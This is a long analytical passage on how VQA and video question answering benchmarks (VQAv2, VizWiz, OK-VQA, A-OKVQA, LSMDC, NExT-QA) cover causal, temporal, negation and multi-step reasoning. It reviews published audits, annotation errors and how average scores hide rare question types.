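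The list omits "no" and "without", so it would miss "Is there no beer?" Searches of COCO captions show how much a short list can leave out. Kamath and colleagues' search for "not" and "n't" matched 0.2% of captions, while *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) reports negation in 0.54%, using a search that included verbs such as "lack" and "miss". Even if the VQA count were only a third of the true figure, negation would appear in only about 0.3% of yes/no questions.

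Negated yes/no questions could account for only a tiny part of Hudson and Manning's figure of 6% for logical questions. Most of the 6% must be other kinds of question, perhaps ones that join two conditions with "and" or "or". A good score on those wouldn't show that a model understands "not".

Researchers who wanted to test negation have generally had to add it themselves. In *VQA-LOL*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) combined existing yes/no questions about the same picture. From "Is there beer?" and "Is the man wearing shoes?" they made questions such as "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" They used only questions on which the annotators had agreed unanimously, so that the new answers followed logically from the old ones. Each pair gave ten new questions, 1.25 million in total. *NegVQA* (2025) instead uses the language model GPT-4o to insert a negation into questions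 from 20 datasets, including VQAv2 and OK-VQA, so that the original answer becomes wrong.

The table below gathers the counts for the rarer kinds of question, apart from those in the GQA comparison.

| Kind of question | Share | Questions counted | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison or reading text | about 6% | 400 from VQAv2 | Hand labels | Whitehead and colleagues, 2021 |
| Causal | 0.92% | VQAv2 validation set | Probably a search for "why" | Weng and colleagues, 2025 |
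| "Why" | 1.10% | VQAv2 training set | Search for "why" | Weng and colleagues, 2025 |
| "Why" | 1.20% | First version of VQA | Opening words | Agrawal and colleagues, 2015 |
| "What time" | 0.67% | First version of VQA | Opening words | Agrawal and colleagues, 2015 |
| Negation | under 0.1% | Yes/no questions in VQA training data | Keyword search | Zhang and colleagues, 2015 |

### Why the mix is skewed

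Part of the skew comes from the instructions to question writers. Workers had to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could easily answer by looking at the picture. The second condition discourages questions that need long chains of inference, which people also find hard, and questions about what happened before or afterwards, which the picture may not settle.

Workers didn't follow the instructions closely either. They were told that the robot could recognise the colours of objects, yet almost 9% of the questions begin with "what color". They were also told that the robot knew where the objects were, which may have discouraged some spatial questions, but probably not many, since the similar hint about colour didn't keep colour questions out.

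Workers saw the earlier questions about a picture, which encouraged variety only within that picture. They could still ask "How many ...?" about thousands of different pictures.

Looking at a picture also influences what people ask about it. Goyal and colleagues noted that people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there is one. Kafle and Kanan found that 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" in the dataset's first version had the answer "yes". Writers who start from what they can see will tend to ask what things are, what colour they are and how many there are. They have little reason to ask about what is absent, which may be one reason negation is so rare.

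Photographs of everyday scenes also contribute to these gaps. Agrawal and colleagues chose COCO images because they contain many objects, so question writers had plenty to name and count, but each image shows only a single moment. Questions about time are still possible, since people wrote far more temporal captions for COCO photographs when Kamath and colleagues asked for them.

Agrawal and colleagues also collected questions about 50,000 clip-art scenes, which allow a rough test of how much the photographs matter. The question writers used the same interface and instructions as for photographs, and the mix of questions was similar. For clip art, 40.66% of answers were yes/no and 14.48% were numbers, compared with 38.37% and 12.31% for photographs. The test can't separate the effect of the instructions from the limits of still pictures, because the clip-art scenes also showed single moments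 in everyday places, such as a living room or a park.

The pairing step in VQAv2 may have made some types even rarer. Workers found a second picture for 78% of the questions, and those questions appear twice in VQAv2, so the dataset grew to about 1.78 times its original size. The share of a type whose questions never got a second picture would fall to 56% (1/1.78) of what it was, and the share of a type whose questions always got one would rise to 112% (2/1.78).

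For "why" questions, which began at 1.20%, this gives a possible range of 0.67% to 1.35%. Their shares in VQAv2, 0.92% and 1.10%, are below 1.20%, which suggests that "why" questions got a second picture less often than average. To pair "Why is the woman holding an umbrella?", a worker needed a similar picture of a woman holding an umbrella for a different reason, which is harder to find than a picture of a train in a different colour.

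### What blind people ask about their photographs

One defence of VQAv2 is that its mix of questions reflects what people naturally want to know about pictures. Whitehead and colleagues argue similarly that the long relational questions in GQA and similar datasets rarely come up when people ask about real photographs, and that tests should measure the abilities people care about. If they are right, compositional questions make up only 3% of VQAv2 because people rarely ask them.

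The workers who wrote VQAv2's questions could already see the picture, and their task was to write a difficult question, not to get an answer they needed. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built a dataset from questions asked by blind people who needed the answers. These users took a picture with a phone app and recorded a spoken question about it. The researchers removed questions that might compromise someone's privacy or safety and collected ten new answers for each of the remaining 31,173.

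The types of answer are very different from those in VQAv2, for which the shares below are the ones Sheng and colleagues reported:

| Answer | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38.36% | 4.80% |
| Number | 12.31% | 1.69% |
| Other | 49.33% | 58.91% |
| Unanswerable | no such category | 34.60% |

Many VizWiz questions have no answer because blind photographers can't check whether the object is in the frame or in focus. Even among the answerable questions, about 10% have yes/no answers (7%) or number answers (3%), compared with half in VQAv2.

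The most common VizWiz question is "What is this?" Users also ask for an expiry date, the temperature setting of an oven or the name on an envelope. About 33% of VizWiz answers have more than one word, compared with about 11% in the first version of VQA. Gurari and colleagues attribute the longer answers partly to the many requests to read text. Only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers are also among the 3,000 most common in VQAv2.

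This is strong evidence against treating VQAv2's large share of yes/no and counting questions as natural. The mix depends on who is asking and what they need. VizWiz isn't a neutral sample of the questions people ask either, since its users had a particular need and often photographed a single object. Its privacy filter also removed pictures of items like addressed mail and financial statements, so requests to read text may have been even more common in the original collection.

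VizWiz is much weaker evidence about causal, temporal or multi-step reasoning, because Gurari and colleagues counted opening words and answer types but didn't label the reasoning each question needed. "What is this?" usually needs only recognition, which fits Whitehead and colleagues' view that long chains are uncommon in practice. But one user asked which of two bags, small or tall, would be appropriate for a gift. Answering that requires comparing the bags and knowing what people use them for, and a count of opening words would record it only as a "which" question.

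## What OK-VQA's knowledge questions ask for

Marino and colleagues built OK-VQA around questions that a person can't answer from the picture alone, because such questions are scarce in VQAv2. Some of them need little reasoning because the answer is a single fact about something in the picture, while others require the answerer to combine several facts. An OK-VQA score is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that the dataset contains questions of the second kind.

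### Recalling a fact and drawing an inference

One OK-VQA question comes with a photograph of an elephant and asks "What is this animal poached for?" Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021), in *Select, Substitute, Search*, break the answer into three steps:

1. Select the words in the question that refer to something in the picture, here "this animal".
2. Substitute the name of that thing, which gives "what is elephant poached for?"
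3. Search a text source, such as the web, for the answer: "tusk".

After the substitution, the picture is no longer needed. The question tests whether a model can recognise an elephant and recall or look up one fact about elephants. It has two hops, like the teddy bear question, but the model never has to work out anything new.

Another OK-VQA question, "What makes the vegetable shown here unhealthy?", has the reference answers "frying" and "grease". The answerer has to see that the vegetable is fried, know that frying adds fat and that a lot of fat is bad for people, and infer from these facts that the cooking is the cause. Looking up the vegetable by name isn't enough, because the vegetable itself isn't unhealthy.

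Whether a question tests reasoning or recall also depends on what the answerer already knows. The answer to "When is best to use this toy?" is "windy days", so the toy is presumably a kite. Someone who has never flown a kite can reason that it needs moving air to stay up. Most people remember that kites go with wind, and a model trained on a large amount of text probably does too. A correct answer doesn't show whether the answerer reasoned or remembered.

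### The 2021 audit

Jain and colleagues sorted OK-VQA's questions by what they require:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object, then finding a fact about it | 18% | "How many chromosomes do these creatures have?" |
| Only reading text in the picture | 7% | "Which of these streets is famous for theater?" |
| Opinion or speculation | 12% | "Can you guess the celebration where the people are enjoying?" |
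| Anything else | 63% | "If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do?" |

Each question counts equally towards the score, so a group's share of the questions is the most percentage points it can contribute, assuming the test set has the same mix.

The object-and-fact questions can therefore add up to 18 points for recognition and recall. A model that answers one of them wrong may still have the fact. When Jain and colleagues ran three standard object detectors on these 2,640 questions, the detectors missed the relevant object in 24.7% of cases. Finding the fact was also a problem, as the researchers' own system, which follows the three steps above, scored 30.7% when it made the substitutions itself and only 37.6% when people had made them correctly.

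Up to 7 points depend on reading signs and labels rather than on outside knowledge. Some of that 7% may be knowledge questions, though. The answer to the theatre question is "Broadway", and a model that only reads the street signs can't tell which street is famous for theatre.

On the 12% of questions that rest on opinion or speculation, a model gets credit for agreeing with the people who answered, so it can raise its score by learning what crowdworkers tend to write. Some of these questions may also involve real inference. The reference answer to the celebration question is the fourth of July, which a person could infer from clues in the picture, but a lucky guess would get the same score.

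Jain and colleagues' audit barely describes the largest group of questions, which makes up 63% of the dataset. They give one example and observe that the questions follow no clear pattern of reasoning, so their figures can't show how much of OK-VQA needs inference. They also found questions that don't need the picture, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?", and questions that need only the picture, such as "Which breed of dog is it?" Both conflict with the claim on Marino and colleagues' project page that manual filtering ensured every question requires outside knowledge.

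### Answers that recur from the training set

Jain and colleagues report that 48.9% of the answers in the test set also occur in the training set. Many systems of the time used this overlap by choosing from the most frequent training answers. This makes guessing easier, because the system only has to pick a plausible answer from a list, but it always fails when the correct answer isn't on the list.

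Jain and colleagues built a dataset, S3VQA, that gives an idea of how much the overlap between training and test answers helps. Only 11.6% of its test answers occur in training. BLOCK, a model that chooses its answer from a list, scored 24.12% on OK-VQA's object-and-fact questions and close to zero on S3VQA. Part of the drop must come from stricter scoring, because S3VQA has only one reference answer per question.

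A system limited to common answers could score higher than 48.9%. Marino and colleagues report that the 2,000 most common answers cover 88.5057% of the test set, which is 4,466 of its 5,046 questions. "Cover" presumably means that at least one reference answer is on the list. The two figures are compatible if Jain and colleagues counted distinct answers, so that a rare answer weighed as much as a common one. In that case, the system could score well above 48.9%, though not above 88.5%. Newer models that write free text don't have this limit, but they can still learn from the training set which answers are common and how to phrase them.

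### Corrections to OK-VQA and its relatives

*Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) notes that the word stemming in OK-VQA version 1.0 put non-words in the answer key, such as "poni tail" for "pony tail". Version 1.1 fixed the stemming but kept the questions.

Reichman, Sundar and colleagues reviewed OK-VQA's questions and answers in *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2* and concluded that 41.4% of the dataset needed correcting and 10.6% needed removing. Out of 14,055 questions, that is about 5,820 corrections and 1,490 removals. If the two groups don't overlap, more than half of the questions needed correcting or removing.

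Faults on this scale affect the gaps between models as well as the overall level of scores. When Reichman and colleagues retrained leading models on the corrected version, the Knowledge Augmented Transformer extended its lead over the others. The result doesn't show whether cleaner training data or a cleaner test mattered more, because both changed at once. Scores on the corrected version aren't comparable with scores on the original.

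A more detailed account of how such faults distort scores comes from Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*. They audited InfoSeek and E-VQA, two newer and larger datasets that supply Wikipedia articles as the source of knowledge, and not OK-VQA. They looked for two faults in the annotations:

- **Unsupported answers.** The supplied articles didn't support the reference answer in about 22% of InfoSeek and 1% of E-VQA. InfoSeek took its answers from Wikidata, a separate database, so even a system that finds the right article and reads it correctly can lose credit.
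- **Underspecified questions.** About 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions allowed several reasonable answers. "How big can this plant become?" doesn't specify height or width, for example.

Ma and colleagues used language models to check the answers against the articles and removed an InfoSeek question only if two models agreed that its answer had no support. They then corrected answers and added missing details to questions. Two people using the right article scored about 92% on a sample of the repaired questions.

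Repairing the InfoSeek questions changed which of two systems, ReflectiVA and IBA, scored higher. ReflectiVA led by 37.3% to 34.5% on the original questions, but IBA led by 42.4% to 38.1% on the repaired versions. In 664 cases where a third system had already found an article about the right subject, clarifying the question alone raised accuracy from 60.1% to 75.1%.

These percentages don't apply to OK-VQA, which has no fixed source to check answers against. But OK-VQA also has underspecified questions. On the chromosome question, some workers gave the number of chromosomes and others the number of pairs. Having several reference answers per question reduces the problem, because either reading can earn credit if a worker chose it.

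### What A-OKVQA changed

*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OK-VQA's successor, criticises the older dataset for leaning towards simple lookup, such as naming a country's capital, and says that most of its questions need little reasoning. Marino and Roozbeh Mottaghi worked on both datasets.

For A-OKVQA, workers had to pass a test before they could write questions. Each question had to depend on the picture, need common sense or specialised knowledge, and take some thought beyond recognising an object. The writing tool showed workers the five most similar existing questions to help them avoid repeats. A model trained on VQAv2 then tried each question, and the researchers dropped those for which it picked the right option. Three other workers reviewed the rest. This process rejected 37,687 questions, or 60%, and left 24,903.

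Removing questions that an older model can answer makes a dataset harder, but the remaining questions don't necessarily require more inference. The model can fail because a question requires an obscure fact, the object is hard to see, or the answer takes several steps of inference.

A-OKVQA also has four answer options for each question, as well as ten free-form answers, so researchers can score a model without exact matching. Workers wrote three short rationales for the answer to each question. In a sample of 1,000 test questions, annotators labelled the knowledge required as common sense about people, visual knowledge, facts of the kind found in databases, or everyday physics. Common sense and visual knowledge were the most frequent. An example of common sense is that a cart with many doughnuts is probably selling them.

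The rationales allow a rough test of whether models fail for lack of knowledge. The best model that Schwenk and colleagues tested, GPV-2, scored 40.7% on free-form answers. Adding a human rationale to the question raised this to 51.7%, but rationales often contain the answer, and with the answer blanked out the score was 43.9%. The explanation without the answer therefore added only about three points, which suggests that GPV-2 often couldn't use the relevant knowledge even when given it. Blanking out a word can make a rationale hard to follow, so this is not a clean measure of inference.

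The correct answer still appears in the training set for 82.7% of A-OKVQA's test questions and 87.6% of its validation questions.

### Counting the steps

Kil, Tavazoee and colleagues (2024), in *II-MMR*, estimated how many hops questions in A-OKVQA and GQA need:

| Hops | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | not used | 48.74% |
| One | 69.03% | 47.53% |
| Two | 30.97% (two or more) | 3.73% |

The two columns use different methods. GQA's questions come from scene graphs, so Kil and colleagues could read the steps off the annotations. They count each relation as one hop, so a question that only requires detecting an object, such as "Is this a truck?", has no hops. "Is the surfer that looks wet wearing a wetsuit?" has one hop, the link between surfer and wetsuit. In GQA's own programs, finding the surfer and checking that he looks wet are also steps, so a question with the two or three steps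 that Hudson and Manning found typical can have one hop or none.

A-OKVQA has no scene graphs, so Kil and colleagues gave BLIP-2, a vision-language model, the picture, the question and the correct answer, and had it write out the reasoning. They counted each sentence as one hop. The human rationales wouldn't have been much better for counting hops, because workers had to keep them to one or two sentences.

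The number of sentences in an explanation is only a rough measure of the number of inferences. To explain which country some planes belonged to, the model wrote two sentences, saying that the planes were in a museum and that the museum was in the USA. But a plane in an American museum need not be American, and the model didn't explain how it knew where the museum was. A single long sentence could also contain several inferences.

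Three people each checked 100 explanations. They judged 82% of the explanations correct, and the number of steps correct in 71% (214 of 300), with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 76% for the second figure. Each person checked different questions, so the check doesn't measure how often people would disagree about the number of steps.

The 29% error rate is nearly as large as the 30.97% share of questions counted as multi-hop. The true share could be as low as about 2%, if every error was a one-hop question counted as multi-hop, or as high as about 60%, if every error was the reverse. The errors probably cancel to some extent, and some, such as counting three hops as two, wouldn't affect the split. Still, the evidence supports "a minority, perhaps a third" better than 30.97%.

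Kil and colleagues also report that their method predicted the number of hops correctly for 88.74% of GQA questions. This doesn't validate the A-OKVQA figures, because that accuracy is for a different procedure, in which a language model breaks the question and answer into relations.

BLIP-2 scored 46.70% on A-OKVQA questions labelled as one-hop and 46.54% on those labelled as having two or more hops, whereas its accuracy on GQA fell steeply as hops increased. Either extra steps don't make A-OKVQA questions harder for this model, or the labels don't track the steps well. The published overall score is 46.05%, but the average of the two scores, weighted by their shares of the questions, would be 46.65%, so the three figures can't all describe the same run on the same questions.

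Even an accurate hop count wouldn't separate recall from inference. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonVQA*, point out that OK-VQA's makers had no control over the number of hops, and they use Wikidata to generate questions with one, two or three. "How tall is this church?" has one hop, and asking for the capital of the country where the church stands has two. They don't count recognising the church as a hop, whereas Kil and colleagues count recognising the teddy bear. Questions with more hops are still chains of lookups, so a model needs more facts to answer them but doesn't have to draw the kind of conclusion that the fried-vegetable example requires.

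### Kinds of reasoning that OK-VQA lacks

None of these audits counts OK-VQA's spatial, temporal, causal or counterfactual questions. An appendix to Marino and colleagues' paper has 48 examples that show what forms such questions take, but because the researchers chose the examples, we can't use them to reliably estimate how common each type is.

Temporal reasoning is the clearest gap. Three of the example questions are about when people invented or first built something, which requires recalling a date. None is about the order or duration of events. The closest is a question about what a baseball player is trying to do, with the answer "steal base".

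Counterfactual reasoning is almost as scarce. Two of the examples pose a hypothetical, and a familiar fact answers each. One is the question about the proper glasses, which would make the picture "pop out" as 3D images do. The other asks which profession to call if something needs fixing (a plumber).

Spatial words occur in the questions, but mainly to identify an object. To answer "Where are the two outer fruits primarily grown?", a model must find the outer fruits and know where they grow, which it could do even if it confuses left and right.

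OK-VQA includes causal questions. Besides the one about the fried vegetable, there is one about what creates a type of cloud and one about what process produced a red area on a chair, which is rust. A person can answer the latter two from memory after recognising the cloud or the rust. None of the three contains the word "why", so the keyword search that probably produced the 1% figure for VQAv2 would have missed them.

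Most multi-step questions in OK-VQA require recognizing something in the image and then recalling one fact. One question asks which American state gets the most of whatever is landing on an umbrella. Answering it requires identifying rain and then recalling the expected answer, Washington. OK-VQA's collection process did not require questions with more steps, or with a step that combines facts instead of retrieving them.

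## What LSMDC's missing-word task covers

Each item in LSMDC's missing-word task is a statement about a film clip with one word removed, so an auditor can't sort the items by the question asked, as they can with VQAv2 and OK-VQA. Researchers still report scores on the task as question answering. For example, *An Empirical Study of End-to-End Video-Language Transformers with Masked Visual Modeling* (2022) treats it as open-ended video question answering.

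An auditor can't classify these items by their opening words, because a sentence that begins with "She" could be missing any kind of word. A keyword search can also misclassify them. "What did the man put down before he opened the door?" is a temporal question, but as a missing-word item the same event might become "He puts down his ____ before he opens the door." A search for "before" would count this item as temporal, although the sentence already gives the order of events and the model only has to recognise what the man is holding. The reasoning an item needs depends on which word is missing, and the program that made the blanks did not take that reasoning into account.

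### Counting word classes

Maharaj and colleagues use a pie chart to divide the training answers into nouns, verbs and everything else, but their text gives no percentages. They describe the items as concerning entities, actions and attributes, which roughly correspond to nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Most answer words occur 100 to 200 times in LSMDC's training set, but the 20 most common each occur at least 1,950 times. The most frequent, "her", fills 12,541 of the 296,960 training blanks, or 4.2%. Together, the top 20 therefore account for at least 16.7% of the blanks.

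"Her" is a pronoun, although the procedure was supposed to keep only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Either the tagging software mislabelled it or the filter let it through, so anyone who uses the word classes should check a sample by hand. According to the organisers' challenge page, *Movie Fill-in-the-Blank*, no answer occurs more than about 3,000 times, which conflicts with the count for "her".

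Even the exact share of blanks for each part of speech would be a poor measure of the reasoning required. A missing verb might name an easily visible action, such as "kisses", or an action that implies a purpose, such as "searches". Adverbs such as "away" and "down" may require a model to follow the direction of a movement, but most blanks probably require no more spatial reasoning than that.

The challenge organisers planned to report results for each part of speech and for categories based on what the clip shows, such as affection, anger or fast motion. No results for these categories appear to have been published. Such results would have shown which scenes models handle badly, but not which inferences they handle badly.

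### One item, step by step

Mazaheri, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Video Fill In the Blank using LR/RL LSTMs with Spatial-Temporal Attentions*, give the example "He ____ up the steps of the stand and away." The reference answer is "runs". A model can narrow down the answer in stages:

1. The grammar calls for a verb in the third person singular.
2. "Up the steps" suggests a verb of movement, such as "runs", "walks", "climbs" or "hurries".
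3. The clip shows how fast the man is moving, which rules out "walks".
4. Several verbs may still fit, and the model has to choose the one the describer used.

The first two steps need only the sentence. The third needs the clip and tests whether the model can recognise a kind of movement. The fourth depends on which words the describer tends to use, since "hurries" could be a fair description and still score zero. The item doesn't test spatial reasoning, because the sentence already gives the man's direction, and answering it doesn't require knowing why he is running.

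*FIBER* (2021), a later fill-in-the-blank test for video, reduces the problem in the fourth step by accepting any answer that matches one from several annotators.

### How much the clip helps people

Maharaj and colleagues tested people on 569 items from the test set. Three workers answered each item by choosing a word from a searchable list. If at least two agreed, their word became the answer. Otherwise, the researchers picked one of their three words at random.

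People who saw only the sentence got 30.2% right, and people who also saw the clip got 68.7%. With 569 items, each figure has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the clip made a large difference. This is the best evidence that the task tests vision, at least for people.

People who were given the clip still missed 31.3% of the blanks. Some of their answers were probably reasonable words that differed from the reference. In a separate check, workers judged the reference word "perfect" in about 80% of cases and sensible but not quite perfect in another 11%. For 16 items, about 3%, they said it made no sense. One of these was "He ____ her", with the answer "eyes". The verb is correct English, but few people outside audio description would think of it.

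### How much the clip helps models

The models that Maharaj and colleagues trained gained far less from the clip than people did. The best text-only model scored 35.0%, and the best model with video scored 36.3%. The text-only model did better than people who saw only the sentence. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this to the describers' regular style, which a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of examples but most workers had never seen.

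Their video model did almost as well with two frames from each clip as with more. This could mean that most items don't depend on how events unfold, or that the model was poor at using motion. Adding motion features to still-frame features raised the score from 35.3% to 35.7%. The sampling margin on a test set of this size is about ±0.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

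Mazaheri and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributed. A model given only the words before the blank scored 15.5%, and one given only the words after it scored 16.5%. Their best text-only model, which used both sides, scored 36.7%. A model given the video without the sentence scored 5.5%, barely more than the roughly 4% expected from always answering "her". With both video and text, a single model scored 40.9%, and a combination of several models scored 43.4%.

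They also made a harder version by removing from each sentence every word that was an answer anywhere in LSMDC, which left more than one blank in about 79% of sentences. Their score with video fell to 19.2%, compared with 17.3% for text alone. Much of the accuracy on the original task therefore comes from the other content words in the sentence.

The highest published score appears to be 63.5%. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering via Frozen Bidirectional Language Models* (Yang, Miech and colleagues, June 2022) reports it for FrozenBiLM, which connects a language model trained on web text to a vision system. FrozenBiLM also used transcripts of the films' speech and scored 58.6% without them. Only 44.3% of the test items had a transcript, so if the whole gain of 4.9 points came from those items, speech raised accuracy on them by about 11 points. The earlier systems in the same comparison scored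 52.9% and 53.7%.

The language model may account for most of the 63.5% score, which is close to the 68.7% that people achieved with the clip. Before any training on LSMDC, Yang and colleagues found that the language model alone scored 47.9% without video or speech, while a version trained on captioned web videos scored 50.9% with visual input. Because this comparison came before training on LSMDC, it doesn't show how much of the final 63.5% depends on the clips.

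*MERLOT Reserve* (2022) reports 31% for a video model that had no training on the task, and suggests that trained systems exploit knowledge of which words are common answers. The language model that scored 47.9% had not trained on LSMDC either, so it could not have learned this from the dataset and must have filled nearly half the blanks from general knowledge of English.

The table compares scores with and without the clip. The rows for Yang and colleagues exclude speech transcripts.

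| Who filled the blanks | Sentence only | Sentence and clip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the study by Maharaj and colleagues | 30.2% | 68.7% | 38.5 |
| Best models of Maharaj and colleagues | 35.0% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Single models of Mazaheri and colleagues | 36.7% | 40.9% | 4.2 |
| Models of Yang and colleagues, before training on LSMDC | 47.9% | 50.9% | 3.0 |
| FrozenBiLM of Yang and colleagues, after training on LSMDC | not reported | 58.6% | unknown |

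The gain column measures visual ability better than the overall score. Most of the rise in the overall score from 36% to 51% came from better prediction of English sentences, not better understanding of film.

### Why film description rarely gives causes

Audio description covers what blind listeners can't get from the soundtrack. According to Maharaj and colleagues, it typically describes people's actions and gestures, the setting and what the characters look like. Listeners still hear the dialogue, which often explains why the characters act as they do. If a character learns on the phone that a friend is hurt and runs out of the house, the describer only needs to mention that she runs out, because listeners have heard the call.

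Intentions and possibilities are also hard to describe as visible facts. A describer can report that a man reaches for a drawer, but viewers usually learn from the story what he wants from it or what would happen if it were locked. Each clip lasts only four or five seconds, so it often shows an action without the earlier event that caused it.

Some descriptions do involve causes or purposes. "Flees" implies a threat, and LSMDC also contains sentences from film scripts, which are less tied to what is on screen. Nobody has counted how often descriptions involve causes or purposes. If "flees" is the missing word, a model might need to detect the pursuer, or it might be able to infer the word from the rest of the sentence.

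Maharaj and colleagues say that their dataset targets the understanding of video, in contrast to MovieQA, a set of questions about film stories. Curtis, Awad and colleagues (2020) argue in *HLVU* that both the LSMDC and MovieQA tasks centre on isolated visual concepts and don't test whether a system understands the characters, relationships and events of a whole film.

Curtis and colleagues were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but their design shows what a test of plot involves. Annotators watch each film at least twice and draw a graph of its characters and their connections. A system has to fill in missing parts of the graph, answer questions about it or trace how one character is linked to another. Tracing a link can take several steps, such as from a school superintendent to a pupil, to the pupil's father and then to the father's friend. LSMDC's task can't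 test a chain like that because it asks for only one missing word about a five-second clip.

### NExT-QA, a dataset built for causes and order

Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2021) observed in *NExT-QA* that questions generated automatically from video descriptions rarely require more than recognising objects and actions. They wanted questions that go beyond description, so their dataset has 52,044 questions written by people about 5,440 everyday videos, which average 44 seconds. Nearly half of the questions are causal.

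| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, "why" | 36% | Why was the toddler crying? |
| Causal, "how" | 12% | How did the lady help the toddler? |
| Temporal, before or after | 16% | What was the lady doing before the toddler fell? |
| Temporal, at the same time | 13% | What was the boy doing when the toddler fell? |
| Descriptive | 23% | Where was this video taken? |

These shares give about 25,000 causal and 15,100 temporal questions across the whole dataset. The mix results from the instructions. The question writers had to choose a type from a menu, and the researchers collected causal questions first, then temporal ones, then descriptive ones. Separate annotators wrote the answers and fixed or deleted bad questions. This process controls coverage much more directly than VQAv2's instruction to workers to stump a smart robot.

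Both the cause and the effect in a causal question had to be visible in the video, such as a toddler's fall and his crying. This rule means the answer doesn't depend on outside knowledge, but it also excludes causes that a viewer has to infer. The causal group includes intentions as well as physical causes, and some of its "how" questions come close to action recognition. For example, the answer to how the lady helped the toddler is that she picked him up. None of the question types is counterfactual.

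The mix of question types also depends on the version of the test. The multiple-choice version leaves out yes/no questions, which are descriptive, so causal and temporal questions make up a larger share of it. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the multiple-choice test split is about 53% causal, 31% temporal and 16% descriptive, and that models can answer some of the questions without seeing the video.

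### What an audit of LSMDC would involve

No published audit sorts LSMDC's blanks by reasoning type, as far as the literature shows. An auditor who wanted to make one would have to label the blanks, not the sentences, and could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of sentences and pick one blank from each, since blanks from the same sentence share a clip and most of their words.
2. Show a labeller the sentence without the clip and ask for all the words that would fit.
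3. Show the clip and ask what information decides between those words, such as an object's identity, the speed of a movement, the order of two events or the reason for an action.
4. Have a second person label the same blanks separately, and report their agreement for each type.

The second step keeps the auditor from saying the task tests reasoning that the sentence makes unnecessary. If "door" is the only word that fits the sentence, a model can fill the blank without the clip, so the blank doesn't test vision.

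A sample of 1,000 blanks would give useful figures for common types. If none of the 1,000 were causal, causal blanks could still make up about 0.3% of the dataset, or roughly 1,050 of its 348,998 blanks. Only about 90 of those would be in the test set, which is too few to score causal reasoning precisely.

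## How an average score hides rare question types

A dataset's headline score gives very little information about a rare type of question, even when the dataset contains thousands of such questions. The score is an average over all questions, so it mostly depends on the common types.

### The score as a weighted sum

An average over questions is also an average over question types, weighted by how common each type is. Let wₖ be the share of questions that belong to type k, and aₖ a model's accuracy on them. If every question has exactly one type, the headline score S is the sum over all types:

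S = Σ wₖ aₖ

Raising the accuracy on type k by one percentage point therefore raises S by wₖ points.

Weng and colleagues put causal questions at 0.92% of VQAv2's validation set. Suppose that a model scores 85% on everything else. Its headline score then depends on its causal accuracy as follows:

- 0% on causal questions: 0.9908 × 85 + 0.0092 × 0 = 84.2%
- 85% on causal questions: 85.0%
- 100% on causal questions: 0.9908 × 85 + 0.0092 × 100 = 85.1%

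The whole range is 0.92 points. With 214,354 questions, the sampling margin on the overall score is only about ±0.15 points, so the drop from 85.0% to 84.2% is larger than chance would produce. But a reader couldn't tell which questions caused it, because a model that did two points worse on yes/no questions, which make up 38% of VQAv2, would lose about as much.

The real range is even narrower, because VQA accuracy rarely gives full marks for explanations. *Visual Question Answering*, the 2016 survey by Kafle and Kanan, reports that more than 59% of "why" questions in the first version of VQA have no answer that three annotators share, so no model can earn full credit on them. People scored 21.50% on "why" questions. If that is the realistic maximum, a model that explains as well as people do would score about 0.2 points higher overall than one that gets every causal question wrong, barely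 more than the sampling margin.

According to the survey, a gain of 15 points on questions that begin with "is" or "are" would raise the overall score on the first version of VQA by 5 points. The same gain on "why" and "where" questions would raise it by 0.6 points, and answering all of them correctly would raise it by only 4.1. Kafle and Kanan repeated most of this example in 2017, when they proposed a different way of averaging.

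These figures follow from weighting each question type by its share of the dataset. "Why" and "where" questions made up 1.20% and 2.90% of the dataset, or 4.1% together, so a 15-point improvement on them raises the overall score by about 0.6 points. The same improvement on "is" and "are" questions raises it by 5 points, which implies that they make up about a third of the dataset.

The gain of 4.1 points assumes that the model starts from zero and ends up perfect. One model that Agrawal and colleagues tested in 2015 scored 23.49% on "where" questions and 13.94% on "why" questions, while people scored 43.56% and 21.50%. Bringing that model up to the human level on both types would have added 0.67 points to its overall score:

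2.90% × (43.56 − 23.49) + 1.20% × (21.50 − 13.94) ≈ 0.58 + 0.09 = 0.67

Its developers could have gained as much by scoring two points higher on "is" and "are" questions. A team that competes on the headline score has little reason to work on explanations.

### Scoring a rare type on its own

Test set size matters as well as coverage. VQAv2 has 1,962 causal questions, enough to score causal reasoning separately with a margin of error of about ±2 points. A smaller test set with the same share of causal questions would have too few for that precision. The margins in the table use the standard 95% formula at an accuracy of 50%, where the margin is widest.

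| Causal questions | Margin on the causal score | Test set needed if 0.92% are causal |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | ±14.4 points | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | about 11,000 |
| 385 | ±5.0 points | about 42,000 |
| 1,962 | ±2.2 points | 214,354 |

OK-VQA's test set has 5,046 questions, about as many as in the first row. On 46 questions, a model that gets 25 right scores 15 points higher than one that gets 18 right, and chance could easily account for that difference.

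The formula treats each answer as right or wrong. VQA accuracy also gives partial credit, which can only make the scores vary less around the same average. VQAv2's paired pictures have the opposite effect, because a model that misreads one is more likely to misread the other.

An extreme case of this is asking a model the same question several times. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that accounting for such repeats can more than triple the standard error. The effect on VQAv2's pairs should be much smaller, because the pictures in each pair differ.

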